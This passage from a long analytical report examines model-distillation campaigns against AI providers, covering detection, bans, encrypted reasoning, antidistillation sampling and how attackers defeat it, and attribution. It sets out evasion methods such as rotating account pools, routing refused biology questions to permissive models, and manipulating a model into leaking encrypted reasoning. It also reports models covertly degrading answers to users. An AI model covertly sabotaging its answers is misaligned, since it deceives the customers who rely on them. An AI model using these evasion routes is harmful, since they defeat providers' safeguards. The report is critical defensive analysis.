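Benchmarking is probably the ordinary use that is hardest to tell from extraction. A company choosing a model may run thousands of test questions through it from several accounts, and those questions are narrow, repetitive and useful for training. The table gives results for one detector from *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, based on earlier weeks than those used in the final test.

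| What the accounts sent | Weeks with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Campaign: generated maths problems | 93% |
| Campaign: generated coding problems | 62% |
| Campaign: broad instructions from the Alpaca dataset | 1% |
| Innocent: a maths benchmark, from 3 or 10 accounts | 79–80% |
| Innocent: a benchmark covering many subjects | 2–7% |

The detector responded to concentration on one subject, whatever the reason. In most weeks it flagged innocent people who were testing a model's maths, and it almost always missed the campaign built from the Alpaca dataset. Its detection rate for the maths campaign varied between 79 and 93 percent across repeated runs, so it was about as likely to flag the innocent testing as the campaign.

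Academic research can look like extraction. A team studying whether a model treats job applicants fairly might send the same application 20,000 times with different names. A competitor wouldn't gain much from the answers, but a detector based on volume and repetition would flag the team.

Synthetic data generation is harder to distinguish from extraction because the customer is also collecting answers for training. Suppose a bank asks Claude to invent 50,000 customer complaints, then uses them to train a small program that sends each complaint to the right department. Anthropic's terms forbid training competing models without its approval, and a complaint sorter hardly competes with Claude. But the bank's requests resemble extraction in their volume, repetition and value for training. The bank differs from a distiller in how it uses the answers, which Anthropic cannot see.

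Coding agents produce heavy, repetitive traffic too. They send the same long instructions with every step and can run through the night. Lee distinguishes distillation that covers a field of knowledge topic by topic from distillation that records how a model uses tools. The second kind involves long chains of tool use and very little variety in the requests, as could a programmer's agent working through a list of bugs. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek relays its own customers' coding sessions. Those requests would come from genuine programmers, so they would resemble ordinary use even more closely.

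Evidence of concealment can help providers tell extraction from ordinary heavy use. A bank normally signs up under its own name and can explain its project if asked, while a campaign depends on false identities. A provider should be more suspicious of extraction-like prompts from accounts paid for with stolen cards than of the same prompts from a known company.

Extraction-like prompts from a fraudulent account are not reliable evidence of extraction among researchers in China, many of whom reach American models through resellers. A doctoral student in Beijing who runs a maths benchmark through a reseller would show both signs without intending to train a model.

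### The privacy cost of inspecting prompts

To recognise a pattern across weeks, a provider has to keep some record of customers' prompts, which can include medical questions, unpublished research and company code. Some business customers have zero-data-retention arrangements, under which the provider does not store their conversations. In the biology section of its September report, Anthropic lists abuse of these arrangements among the ways that researchers linked to foreign states evade its controls. It argues that identifying misuse requires at least some data retention.

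The people whose data an investigation exposes may never have chosen to use the provider. Anthropic could report that Moonshot's relay carried Chengdu camera footage and a state company's passwords only because it had examined those conversations. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot caused the exposure by sending the material, but Anthropic then looked through it as part of its investigation. A provider could reduce this harm by using software to remove names and credentials before analysts read the conversations.

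Analyzing conversations in aggregate reduces how much people have to read. The batch detectors convert prompts to embeddings and score whole groups, so an analyst only has to look at groups that trigger an alarm. In the WildChat study, only software processed the conversations, and the published results covered groups of tens to thousands of accounts. Claude's self-assessments can also reduce reading, because a reviewer can start with a one-sentence explanation and open the conversation only if necessary.

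Aggregation doesn't remove the privacy risk. Embeddings are designed to preserve the meaning of prompts, so a store of them is still sensitive. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* warns that combining all users' prompts into one statistic can open side channels, indirect ways for an outsider to learn about the data. For instance, an attacker might send chosen prompts and learn something about other users from whether the monitor reacts.

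Providers can do part of this work without using prompts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* uses only the times at which requests arrive and answers finish. Given a fifth of a pool's accounts, its method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts 92 to 100 percent of the time for several kinds of pool. This took 20 minutes of traffic in tests that included between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts. The times still reveal a little about an answer's content, because its length gives some hint of what it contains.

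A provider could use the timing of requests to find accounts run by the same operator, and then read a small sample of their prompts to learn whether they come from a bank, a reseller or a laboratory. The provider still has to read some prompts because timing doesn't reveal the operator's purpose, but this approach can reduce the number of people whose prompts it reads.

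## What providers do when they suspect a campaign

A provider that suspects a campaign can refuse requests, close accounts, ask customers to prove who they are, or change what the model returns. It usually has to choose before it is sure who it is dealing with, so its response also burdens some customers who have nothing to do with extraction.

### Blocking and banning

Blocking a request is the mildest response. The operator loses one answer, and an innocent customer at least sees the refusal and can rephrase or complain. But the operator also learns from refusals. Claude rejected most of the 12,000 test requests that one laboratory sent, and Anthropic says the laboratory then built a larger campaign on those that worked.

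Bans force the operator to buy new accounts, and how much this costs depends largely on how quickly the provider bans each one. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $10 and sends 860 requests a day, the average at Alibaba's peak. The accounts needed for a million requests would cost about $12,000 if the provider bans each one after a day, and about $280,000 if it bans each one after an hour.

Bans can also hurt companies whose API keys have been stolen. Operators often use these keys, and if the provider closes the whole account, the company loses access too. Cancelling only the stolen key does less damage, though the company still has to replace it in its software.

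When a provider bans a linked group of accounts all at once, the operator learns less about how they were detected, but a mistake affects hundreds of people instead of one. Even a correctly linked group may carry innocent traffic. Just Security describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously and deliberately mixed extraction with unrelated requests.

### Where the traffic goes next

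Alibaba's campaign shows how little one ban may achieve. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic doesn't say when this happened or how far the traffic fell in between, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban delayed Alibaba by an hour or several days.

The move may still have helped Anthropic. If one pool of accounts stops sending requests and another soon starts sending the same fixed instruction, the provider has good evidence that one customer is using both. It would need to match the requests themselves, because some of these accounts also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

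A platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude recovered in a similar way. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the platform's accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays it used. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. It also changed its software, with Claude writing much of the code, so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

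Zhipu's campaign moved between providers for the same reason. When Fable's cyber safeguards drove its operators away, they turned to two models they judged less protected, one from another American laboratory and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. If a provider protects only its newest model, operators can switch to an older one that is nearly as good. But extending the same safeguards to older models would inconvenience customers who chose them partly because they refuse fewer requests.

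### Banning at once or continuing to watch

An immediate ban stops the operator from collecting more data but also warns it that it has been detected. If the provider waits, it can find more of the accounts, learn what the operator wants and perhaps identify the company behind it. But the operator keeps collecting data in the meantime. At Alibaba's peak rate, an operator collects 52,000 exchanges, the number of training pairs in Alpaca, in about 25 minutes.

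MiniMax's campaign is the best public example of what a provider can learn by watching an operation in progress. Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and says this gave it "unprecedented" visibility. It saw MiniMax switch to a new Claude model, and could compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public plans. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges took place after it detected the campaign, so outsiders can't judge whether watching was worth it.

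It is less clear how long OpenAI knew about the July campaign before disrupting it. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted low-level activity on 1 July and fully disrupted the campaign on 28 July, which suggests that it watched for four weeks. However, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says only that the earliest observed activity occurred in the first week of July. Investigators might have noticed the surge on 24 July and then found the earlier activity in old logs.

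A long wait before banning seems hard to justify if the provider only wants to find the accounts. The timing method in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers* needed only 20 minutes of traffic once some of a pool's accounts were known. Establishing which company is responsible may take much longer. A provider could ban most of the pool and leave a few accounts open under tight limits, to keep watching the operator without supplying millions of answers, but a careful operator might become suspicious that those few had survived.

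### Asking for identification

When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, they can require customers to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. An operator with 5,000 accounts then needs 5,000 convincing identities, which cost much more than 5,000 email addresses, even with the forgeries and recruited strangers that resellers already use.

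The identity check takes a legitimate customer a few minutes, but she must give a government ID and a picture of her face to a company that previously asked only for a card number. Some people have good reasons to object, such as a journalist who doesn't want her name attached to her questions. A customer whose documents have expired may lose access in the middle of a project. People who travel or use a privacy service are also more likely to appear to be in an unsupported country.

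It is difficult to say how often these checks and bans hit the wrong people. In describing the process, Anthropic doesn't say how many customers failed wrongly or got their accounts back, or how to appeal. Users on Chinese social media have complained of sudden suspensions. If they were in China, they had broken the regional rule, so the bans were correct on that ground even if none of them had ever helped to train a model. A customer in Singapore whom Anthropic mistook for one of them would have a stronger complaint. Counting both as "disrupted accounts" would hide this difference.

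### Summarising the reasoning

A provider can also leave a suspected account open but give its operators less to learn from. If it shows all users a summary instead of the full reasoning trace, it doesn't need to decide which accounts are suspicious. Legitimate customers lose some ability to check how the model reached its answer, but they gain a little protection because summaries can keep memorised passwords or keys from leaking.

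The evidence that summaries protect a model has weakened. In OpenAI's experiment, student models generally learned less from summaries than from full traces. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that researchers usually test a student straight after distillation, whereas a real laboratory would then train it further by reinforcement learning.

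Researchers trained a small Llama model on maths in two ways, using either a teacher's full reasoning or an approximation that a weak model had rebuilt from summaries. Immediately after distillation, the student trained on full reasoning scored higher. After reinforcement learning, the gap on the harder tests had essentially disappeared. The result was similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. This is probably because distillation only has to get the student to solve hard problems sometimes, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably.

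Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct the approximate reasoning. That goes further than their experiments, in which no student model trained with both methods had more than 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and every task was maths. Long coding tasks may depend more on details that a summary leaves out. Even so, a provider should not rely on a test that stops where a serious competitor would continue.

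### Locking the conversation

Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so Anthropic sends that reasoning to API customers in encrypted "thinking blocks", which they can't read but their software returns with the next message. OpenAI also encrypts reasoning. It says the operators in its July case manipulated the model into reproducing the encrypted contents, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI has since fixed the fault they used.

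Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a newer restriction aimed at the same problem. The API now rejects a request if the instructions, tools or messages before a returned thinking block have changed, because distillers commonly edit the earlier conversation to expose the reasoning. A developer can choose to have the API discard the block instead, but Claude then works without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

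Many ordinary programs edit earlier messages. A coding agent may shorten a long conversation to save money, insert a reminder, or add a tool halfway through a job. Anthropic offers other ways to do these things, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a customer who deletes a password from an earlier message should also remove every thinking block after the point where the password first appeared. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

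Anthropic applied the rule first to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, where it sees the most abuse. This spared established customers but presumably made older accounts more valuable to resellers. The rule covers every account on the strongest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but older accounts can still edit conversations with Opus 5.5.

On several recent models, only the account that produced a thinking block, or a linked account such as another in the same company, can use it. The API can also ignore blocks from accounts that are no longer in good standing. A ban therefore sets the operator back more than it used to, because saved conversations lose their hidden reasoning when the operator moves to new accounts. A ban doesn't affect reasoning that the operator has already turned into plain text.

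### Answers that make poor training data

Another idea is to let the model answer but choose words that a student would learn badly from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the best-known method. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing at random among the possible next tokens according to their probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes those probabilities:

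chance of a token ∝ exp(log *p*(teacher) ÷ *τ* + *λ* × Δ)

Here *p*(teacher) is the probability the teacher normally gives the token, and *τ* is the temperature, which controls how readily the model picks unlikely tokens. Δ estimates how much training on the token would harm a student, and *λ* sets the weight of that harm. When *λ* is zero, the model writes normally.

To estimate the harm, the provider uses a small stand-in called a proxy student, since it doesn't know what the real student looks like. Software works out which change to the proxy's internal numbers would make it worse at a chosen test, and makes a copy with a small step *ε* in that direction. Then it compares the two:

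Δ = (log *p*(worsened proxy) − log *p*(proxy)) ÷ *ε*

A token scores highly if the worsened proxy is more likely than the original to produce it. Training on that token should push a student model towards the worse version. The provider prepares the two proxies once, so the extra computation for each token is running both small models.

The next table illustrates the trade-off using invented numbers and a temperature of 1. In the mild setting, *λ* × Δ is −0.5 for the useful step, +0.5 for the vague remark and +2 for the stray word.

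| Possible next token | Normal chance | Mild setting | *λ* five times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a useful step | 60% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Starts a vague remark | 39.99% | 64% | 68% |
| A stray word | 0.01% | 0.07% | 31% |

At the mild setting, the answer gets vaguer but still makes sense. At the stronger one, nearly a third of the choices at this point are nonsense.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on school maths problems, using three different models as teacher, proxy and student. The teacher could still get 70 percent of answers right while producing traces that made the student worse when it trained on them. Raising the temperature did the same harm only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent.

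Their sample traces are less reassuring than the accuracy figures. When the teacher's accuracy is 82 percent, the trace for a problem about a girl saving for a wallet is nearly normal, except that the answer calls her "Stingy Betty". At 71 percent, the trace for a problem about a painter's sales begins with stray words such as "fiber" and a claim that the model can't help with sales calculations, before the model solves the problem correctly. A test that marks only the final answer would count this as a success. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) makes the same criticism and argues that a defence should also keep the reasoning fluent and usable.

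Other successors edit the trace instead of steering every word. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that its rewritten traces cut a student model's score on a general knowledge test to about 10 percent, close to guessing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method that changes only a few influential parts of each trace and takes into account the chance that the operator will notice.

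### Attempts to defeat it

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the antidistillation experiment with a slightly less passive attacker. The original attacker asked each question once and trained on the unedited answers. The new attacker deleted repetitive passages from the answers before training, which required no extra requests. This was enough to raise the student model's performance above its untrained level at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70 percent accuracy.

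They then let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three mildest settings. Anyone with thousands of fraudulent accounts can send twice as many requests.

Libon and colleagues argue that an attacker should get at least as many attempts as a legitimate customer would need. If a defence lowers accuracy from 80 to 70 percent and each attempt is independent, the average number of attempts needed for a correct answer rises from 1.25 to 1.43 for both. With that allowance, the student recovered nearly fully at the stronger settings they examined. In practice, the customer may be worse off than the attacker, because a laboratory collecting maths solutions often has an answer key and can tell when to try again, while someone who needs the answer usually can't.

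Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the method still harmed students that were given reinforcement learning after distillation. They used three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent of its normal level. All three hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings had nearly caught up with one trained on clean answers, and did better than a model that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also left the teacher of little use. They think that even a 10 percent loss would be too much for a commercial service, because customers would go to a competitor.

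Neither team tested the 2026 successors, so those may hold up better. But most results for the successors so far come from their designers, and the original method also looked strong until others attacked it.

### Altering answers in secret

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI told American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected extraction to make it less useful. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice more narrowly, as applying to requests the provider judges malicious with high confidence, and says the provider would not tell the user about the change.

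A provider may prefer to alter answers quietly because the operator then keeps paying for bad data, instead of moving elsewhere as it would after a ban. Doubt could also help the provider, since a laboratory that suspects one answer in twenty is faulty has to check all twenty.

A limited form of this already exists. Libon and colleagues report that a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, revealed hidden code that added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. They class it as a defence against distillation. This measure seems less harmful than giving customers worse answers.

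The agencies' advice is hard to carry out because, they also say, Chinese developers run quality checks to detect countermeasures. An alteration has to be small enough to pass those checks and large enough to survive later training. In tests by Javaheri and colleagues, the damage that survived was obvious. The tests used small models and one method, so a provider might find a better method, but it would have to guess how the alteration affects a student model it can't examine.

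Secrecy may not be necessary. Fable notifies users when it passes a cybersecurity request to a weaker model (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). If Anthropic's account is right, visible safeguards were enough to make Zhipu give up on Fable.

Altered answers would also reach people who have no part in extraction. If Anthropic had altered the replies that Moonshot passed off as Kimi's, an engineer in China who never chose to use Claude could have put faulty code into a company's systems. Programmers who share a reseller's accounts with a laboratory would face the same risk.

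Providers also misidentify legitimate customers, who made up about two in three flagged accounts in the earlier example of a very accurate detector. If the provider banned all the flagged accounts, thousands of people would complain, and it would soon learn that something was wrong. If it secretly gave them worse answers instead, legitimate customers might conclude that the model wasn't very good. The provider would receive few complaints and could wrongly conclude that its detector was accurate.

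When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a paragraph in the accompanying 319-page document disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker help with requests related to advanced AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests a day on a service that receives 100 million. Goldman reports an angry reaction within hours, including from safety researchers who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage", and a former Anthropic researcher complained that it would hold back people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

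Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Those limits depended on what a customer asked for. The agencies want providers to act on signs of a campaign, which is easier to defend if the signs include stolen cards or a known group of fraudulent accounts. But the effect on a customer who gets deliberately worse answers by mistake is the same. A provider that follows the agencies' advice should at least have a person confirm each group of accounts first and record every altered answer, so that it can tell a wrongly targeted customer which work to redo.

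## How accounts are traced to a company, and where the tracing fails

A provider needs evidence that accounts belong together and break its rules before it bans them as a group. It also needs evidence of who was using the accounts before it publicly accuses a company such as Moonshot or Alibaba. Many accusations also extend to the company's management or the Chinese government, and evidence that is good enough for one of these steps may be useless for the next.

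### Four separate claims

| Claim | Useful evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One operator controls the accounts | Shared cards, synchronised traffic, a common prompt template | The operator may be a reseller |
| The operator works for a particular company | Staff names in the data sent with requests, the company's own code or customer data | An employee may be acting without her managers' knowledge |
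| The company directed the work | A large budget, managers' instructions, changes to the company's servers | The company may have told no officials |
| A government knew about it | Reports to officials, intercepted messages, witnesses | The government may have known but ordered nothing |

Public statements often blur these claims. In April 2026, a White House memo by Kratsios blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", as Lawfare quotes it. The phrase describes where the operators are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported the same memo as an accusation against "China-backed actors", which implies state support, and its headline named China itself. A State Department cable from the same week, according to TechRadar, asked diplomats to raise concerns about "adversaries' extraction and distillation", although the organisations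 it mentioned were DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Investigators of computer break-ins have faced this problem for decades. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Tactical analysis covers how the intruders got in, operational analysis covers what they were after and what sort of organisation could have done it, and strategic analysis covers who is responsible and why. They argue that attribution is a matter of degree, and that technical traces alone seldom establish who is responsible.

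In DeepSeek's February campaign, for example, the shared payment methods and synchronised traffic were tactical evidence that somebody was coordinating the accounts. The requests for politically safe answers about dissidents were operational evidence, since they suggested a developer preparing a chatbot for China. Several companies fit that description, so Anthropic needed other evidence to identify DeepSeek.

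### What "high confidence" means

US intelligence agencies use two separate scales, one of which is for probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent.

The other scale, confidence, describes the quality of the evidence. According to the agencies' January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, high confidence generally requires good information from several sources, while moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration. In that assessment, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the NSA had moderate confidence. The agencies also warned that high-confidence judgements can be wrong.

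Anthropic said in February that it had attributed each campaign to a specific laboratory with "high confidence", but it didn't define the term. It used the phrase again in September. Readers can't tell whether the phrase refers to the intelligence agencies' standard or means only that Anthropic's investigators felt sure, or whether it covers who gave the orders as well as who employed the operators.

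### The published evidence for each company

In February, Anthropic listed four kinds of evidence: network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure, and in some cases reports from industry partners who had seen the same operators. In September, it described in detail what the companies had done but mostly didn't say how it had identified them. For Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, the table therefore gives the published details that seem most likely to have helped identify them.

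| Company | Details that connect it to the accounts | Who accuses it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Metadata traced to specific researchers; its own customers' questions arriving at Claude | Anthropic, OpenAI, US agencies |
| Moonshot | Metadata matching senior staff's public profiles; its own customers' questions arriving at Claude | Anthropic, OpenAI, US agencies |
| MiniMax | Metadata, infrastructure, timing against its product plans | Anthropic, US agencies |
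| Alibaba | Use of Claude to build its internal AI systems | Anthropic, US agencies |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Employees' reasons for choosing less protected models | Anthropic, US agencies |
| Xiaomi | Its own customers' sessions arriving at Claude | Anthropic |
| SenseTime | Use of Claude to write its distillation software | Anthropic |
| StepFun | Pools of employee accounts; a list of US models it used | US agencies |

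Request metadata is information sent with a prompt, such as an email address, a time zone or the name of a folder on the user's computer. Anthropic doesn't say which kind it used. Suppose a coding tool sends the folder name "zhangwei/kimi-training" with each request, and Moonshot employs a researcher called Zhang Wei. The match suggests a link to Moonshot, but hundreds of thousands of people in China have that name, and anyone can name a folder after Kimi. If a dozen accounts carry the names of a dozen people from one team, coincidence is no longer a reasonable explanation. Anthropic gives no numbers, so outsiders don't know which case applied.

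Someone could also plant such clues. The profiles that Anthropic matched to Moonshot's staff were public, so another company could have copied the names to get Moonshot blamed. This seems unlikely for a campaign of 3.4 million exchanges, since the impostor would also have had to spend a long time sending requests that made sense as Moonshot's work. Planted clues would be a more serious worry if a few names were the only evidence.

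Timing is weaker evidence. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If all seven companies that Anthropic accused in September kept to that pace, one of them would release a major model about every 26 days, and almost any campaign would end shortly before a launch by one of them. The evidence against MiniMax is stronger because Anthropic was watching the campaign before the launch. It would be stronger still if Anthropic had recorded a prediction of the launch date beforehand, but Anthropic doesn't say that it did.

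Corroboration by another provider helps most when that provider has evidence of its own. If OpenAI and Anthropic both see traffic from the same proxy and conclude that Moonshot is behind it, they may be making the same mistake. If OpenAI has a billing record and Anthropic has a staff member's name, the two are much harder to explain away. Anthropic doesn't say which of its February cases had corroboration, or what the partners saw. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. That supports the link to DeepSeek's staff, but outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's claim either.

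Much of the September report describes things that a provider could hardly learn from network logs. Anthropic knows how DeepSeek's servers examined incoming requests and tagged certain customers, and why Zhipu's employees switched models. Employees probably used Claude to write the software or discuss the work, as Anthropic says happened at SenseTime. If an engineer asks Claude to fix the program that forwards Kimi's customers to Claude, the conversation contains an insider's description of the operation, which is stronger evidence than any network address. Anthropic doesn't say whether it has conversations like this for every company.

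Customers' conversations can also identify a company, since few other organisations have them. But many of the Xiaomi sessions had passed through outside routing services, which could have saved copies. The sessions alone would therefore not show whether the company was Xiaomi or one of those services.

### Whether the company directed it

The relays are the best published evidence that a company, and not just some of its employees, was responsible. A researcher with a few rented accounts can collect Claude's answers without telling anyone, but replacing the answers that Kimi's customers see requires control of Kimi's servers and would be hard to hide from the people who run them.

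A provider can test for a relay fairly easily. Anthropic's staff, for example, could send Kimi an unusual sentence and search Claude's logs for it. If such sentences repeatedly appeared there within seconds, Moonshot's service would almost certainly be passing questions to Claude. Anthropic hasn't said whether it ran such a test.

Spending is another clue to who approved a campaign. Suppose an exchange costs 5 cents at list price and a reseller takes off 80 percent. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would then cost $1,500, which a research team might spend without asking permission. The 151 million attributed to Alibaba would cost about $1.5 million, which someone with a budget would presumably have had to approve.

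The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and argue that the campaigns' scale and sophistication show that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Scale is reasonable evidence that managers knew about the work, but much weaker evidence of how far the models depended on it, since a company can spend heavily on something that turns out to be only modestly useful.

Some of the evidence about Zhipu comes from people other than its accusers. Two people familiar with the matter told reporters that the company had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, according to a story carried by The Business Times. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Zhipu did not immediately respond. If that person is right, distillation was part of the plan for a flagship model, which makes it hard to blame a few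 employees acting alone. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, who did not say how Zhipu had obtained its access or which provider's safeguards had hindered it.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's September report discloses more about other kinds of misuse. For the Chinese dating-app studio, it gives domain names, a network address and the names of the apps, so other investigators can look for the same operator. In a Russian espionage case, Anthropic compared its findings with public reporting on a known hacking group, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods. The distillation cases have no such list of indicators, and outsiders have not seen the metadata, staff profiles, network addresses or partners' reports.

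There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing the metadata could expose named researchers to harassment, perhaps after being wrongly identified, and would show operators what to remove next time. Rid and Buchanan recognise that investigators can lose sources through disclosure, but argue that it also makes an attribution more credible and lets others improve it. Anthropic could disclose more without naming anyone, by stating how many accounts it traced to each company's staff and how many independent kinds of evidence it had for each.

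### When one pool serves several companies

Resellers make accounts harder to trace to a company. OpenAI, quoted in Computer Weekly, has said that resellers give operators ways to "obfuscate their identities and activities". A network address may lead only to the reseller's server, and the payment card may belong to the merchant who opened the account.

In a shared account pool like the one that carried traffic for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a provider can identify one customer correctly and still attribute the rest of the traffic to the wrong company. Suppose an account in such a pool sends 1,000 requests in a day, of which 600 contain Alibaba's fixed instruction, 100 contain conversations with Xiaomi's MiMo, and 300 are coding questions with no distinguishing marks. If the provider attributes whole accounts, it counts all 1,000 requests as Alibaba's. If it attributes each request separately,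 it can assign 700 but must leave the other 300 unattributed, because they could come from DeepSeek or from an individual user, such as a student in Wuhan.

Staff names don't solve this, because a name in one request identifies at most its sender, and the next request through the same account may come from somebody at a different company. Anthropic describes its 151 million exchanges as "attributable to Alibaba" but doesn't explain how it divided the traffic in the shared accounts. The total could be too low if Anthropic counted only requests with the fixed instruction, and would be too high if it counted whole accounts.

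### Purchased conversations

A laboratory that buys saved conversations from a reseller may have no account of its own to trace. Even if Anthropic correctly traced the accounts that produced those conversations, it would identify only the reseller.

SenseTime seems to have been easier to identify because it also used Claude directly for its distillation work. Another buyer could write its distillation software with a Chinese model, or by hand, and leave no record of that work at Anthropic. To connect that buyer to the conversations, investigators would need an invoice, a cooperative vendor, a former employee, or signs in the trained model.

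### OpenAI's "core cluster"

OpenAI made a narrower accusation about the campaign it disrupted in July. It said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence or reasoning for this and refused to share more "for security reasons".

OpenAI deserves credit for the narrow wording, because it could easily have blamed Moonshot for everything. But the wording doesn't show how much of the campaign was Moonshot's. If the core cluster contained 500 of the 15,000 suspicious users, nearly 97 percent of the suspicious users would have no named operator, and a headline attributing the whole campaign to Moonshot would be badly misleading. "On behalf of" could also refer to employees, contractors or a data supplier.

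OpenAI can't identify the remaining users by their method alone. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, so more than one group had found it. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same kind of technique against Claude. Two people who send nearly identical prompts may have learned the technique from the same forum.

Anthropic's September report makes OpenAI's account more plausible. It accuses Moonshot of collecting hidden reasoning from Claude between May and July, which overlaps with OpenAI's case, and it draws on Anthropic's logs rather than OpenAI's. But the two attributions may not be fully independent, because the companies share information about such campaigns.

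### Seven companies and six

Anthropic named seven companies in September and the US agencies named six. Both named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. Only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime, and only the agencies named StepFun.

The agreement on five names may be weaker confirmation than it seems, because some of it may rest on the same evidence. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the relevant authorities, and the agencies may have relied on them. The agencies must have had other sources too, since their claims also cover GPT, Gemini and Grok, and they may have intelligence they can't publish.

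Both sides could be right despite the differences. The agencies introduce their six names with "including", so they don't claim the list is complete. They say StepFun took data from four Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026, while Anthropic's September cases cover campaigns it detected since February 2026. StepFun may have stopped by then. Anthropic's February disclosure also omits StepFun, so Anthropic may have overlooked it, lacked enough evidence to name it, or handled the case privately.

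### Checking the agencies' dates

Outsiders can partly check the agencies' claim that DeepSeek extracted data from 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the release dates of most of the American models are well known.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Before the first R1? | By the end of June 2025? |
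|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The table omits two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI never sold models under exactly those names. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025.

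So at most three of the 12 models existed when DeepSeek released the first R1. DeepSeek could have used the rest only for later versions. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. It could have used Claude 3.7 for the May update of R1, for example, and GPT-5 for V3.2.

Later versions don't solve the whole problem, because the agencies also say when the extraction took place. Grok 4 came out on 9 July, which might count as mid-2025. But without access to unreleased versions, nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could have bought answers from Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 by then, so either the period is wrong or those three models don't belong on the list.

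The lists for MiniMax and Moonshot have similar flaws. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro about three weeks after MiniMax first released M2, though an updated M2 could explain that. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and train on, so using it breaks no regional rule. The dates for StepFun fit, since every model on its list was available by the end of 2025.

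The agencies may still be right about DeepSeek despite these mistakes. They may have found the names in DeepSeek's files or traffic and then summarised the dates carelessly. But the list is poor evidence about the first R1, the model that started the controversy, partly because it omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 rivalled.

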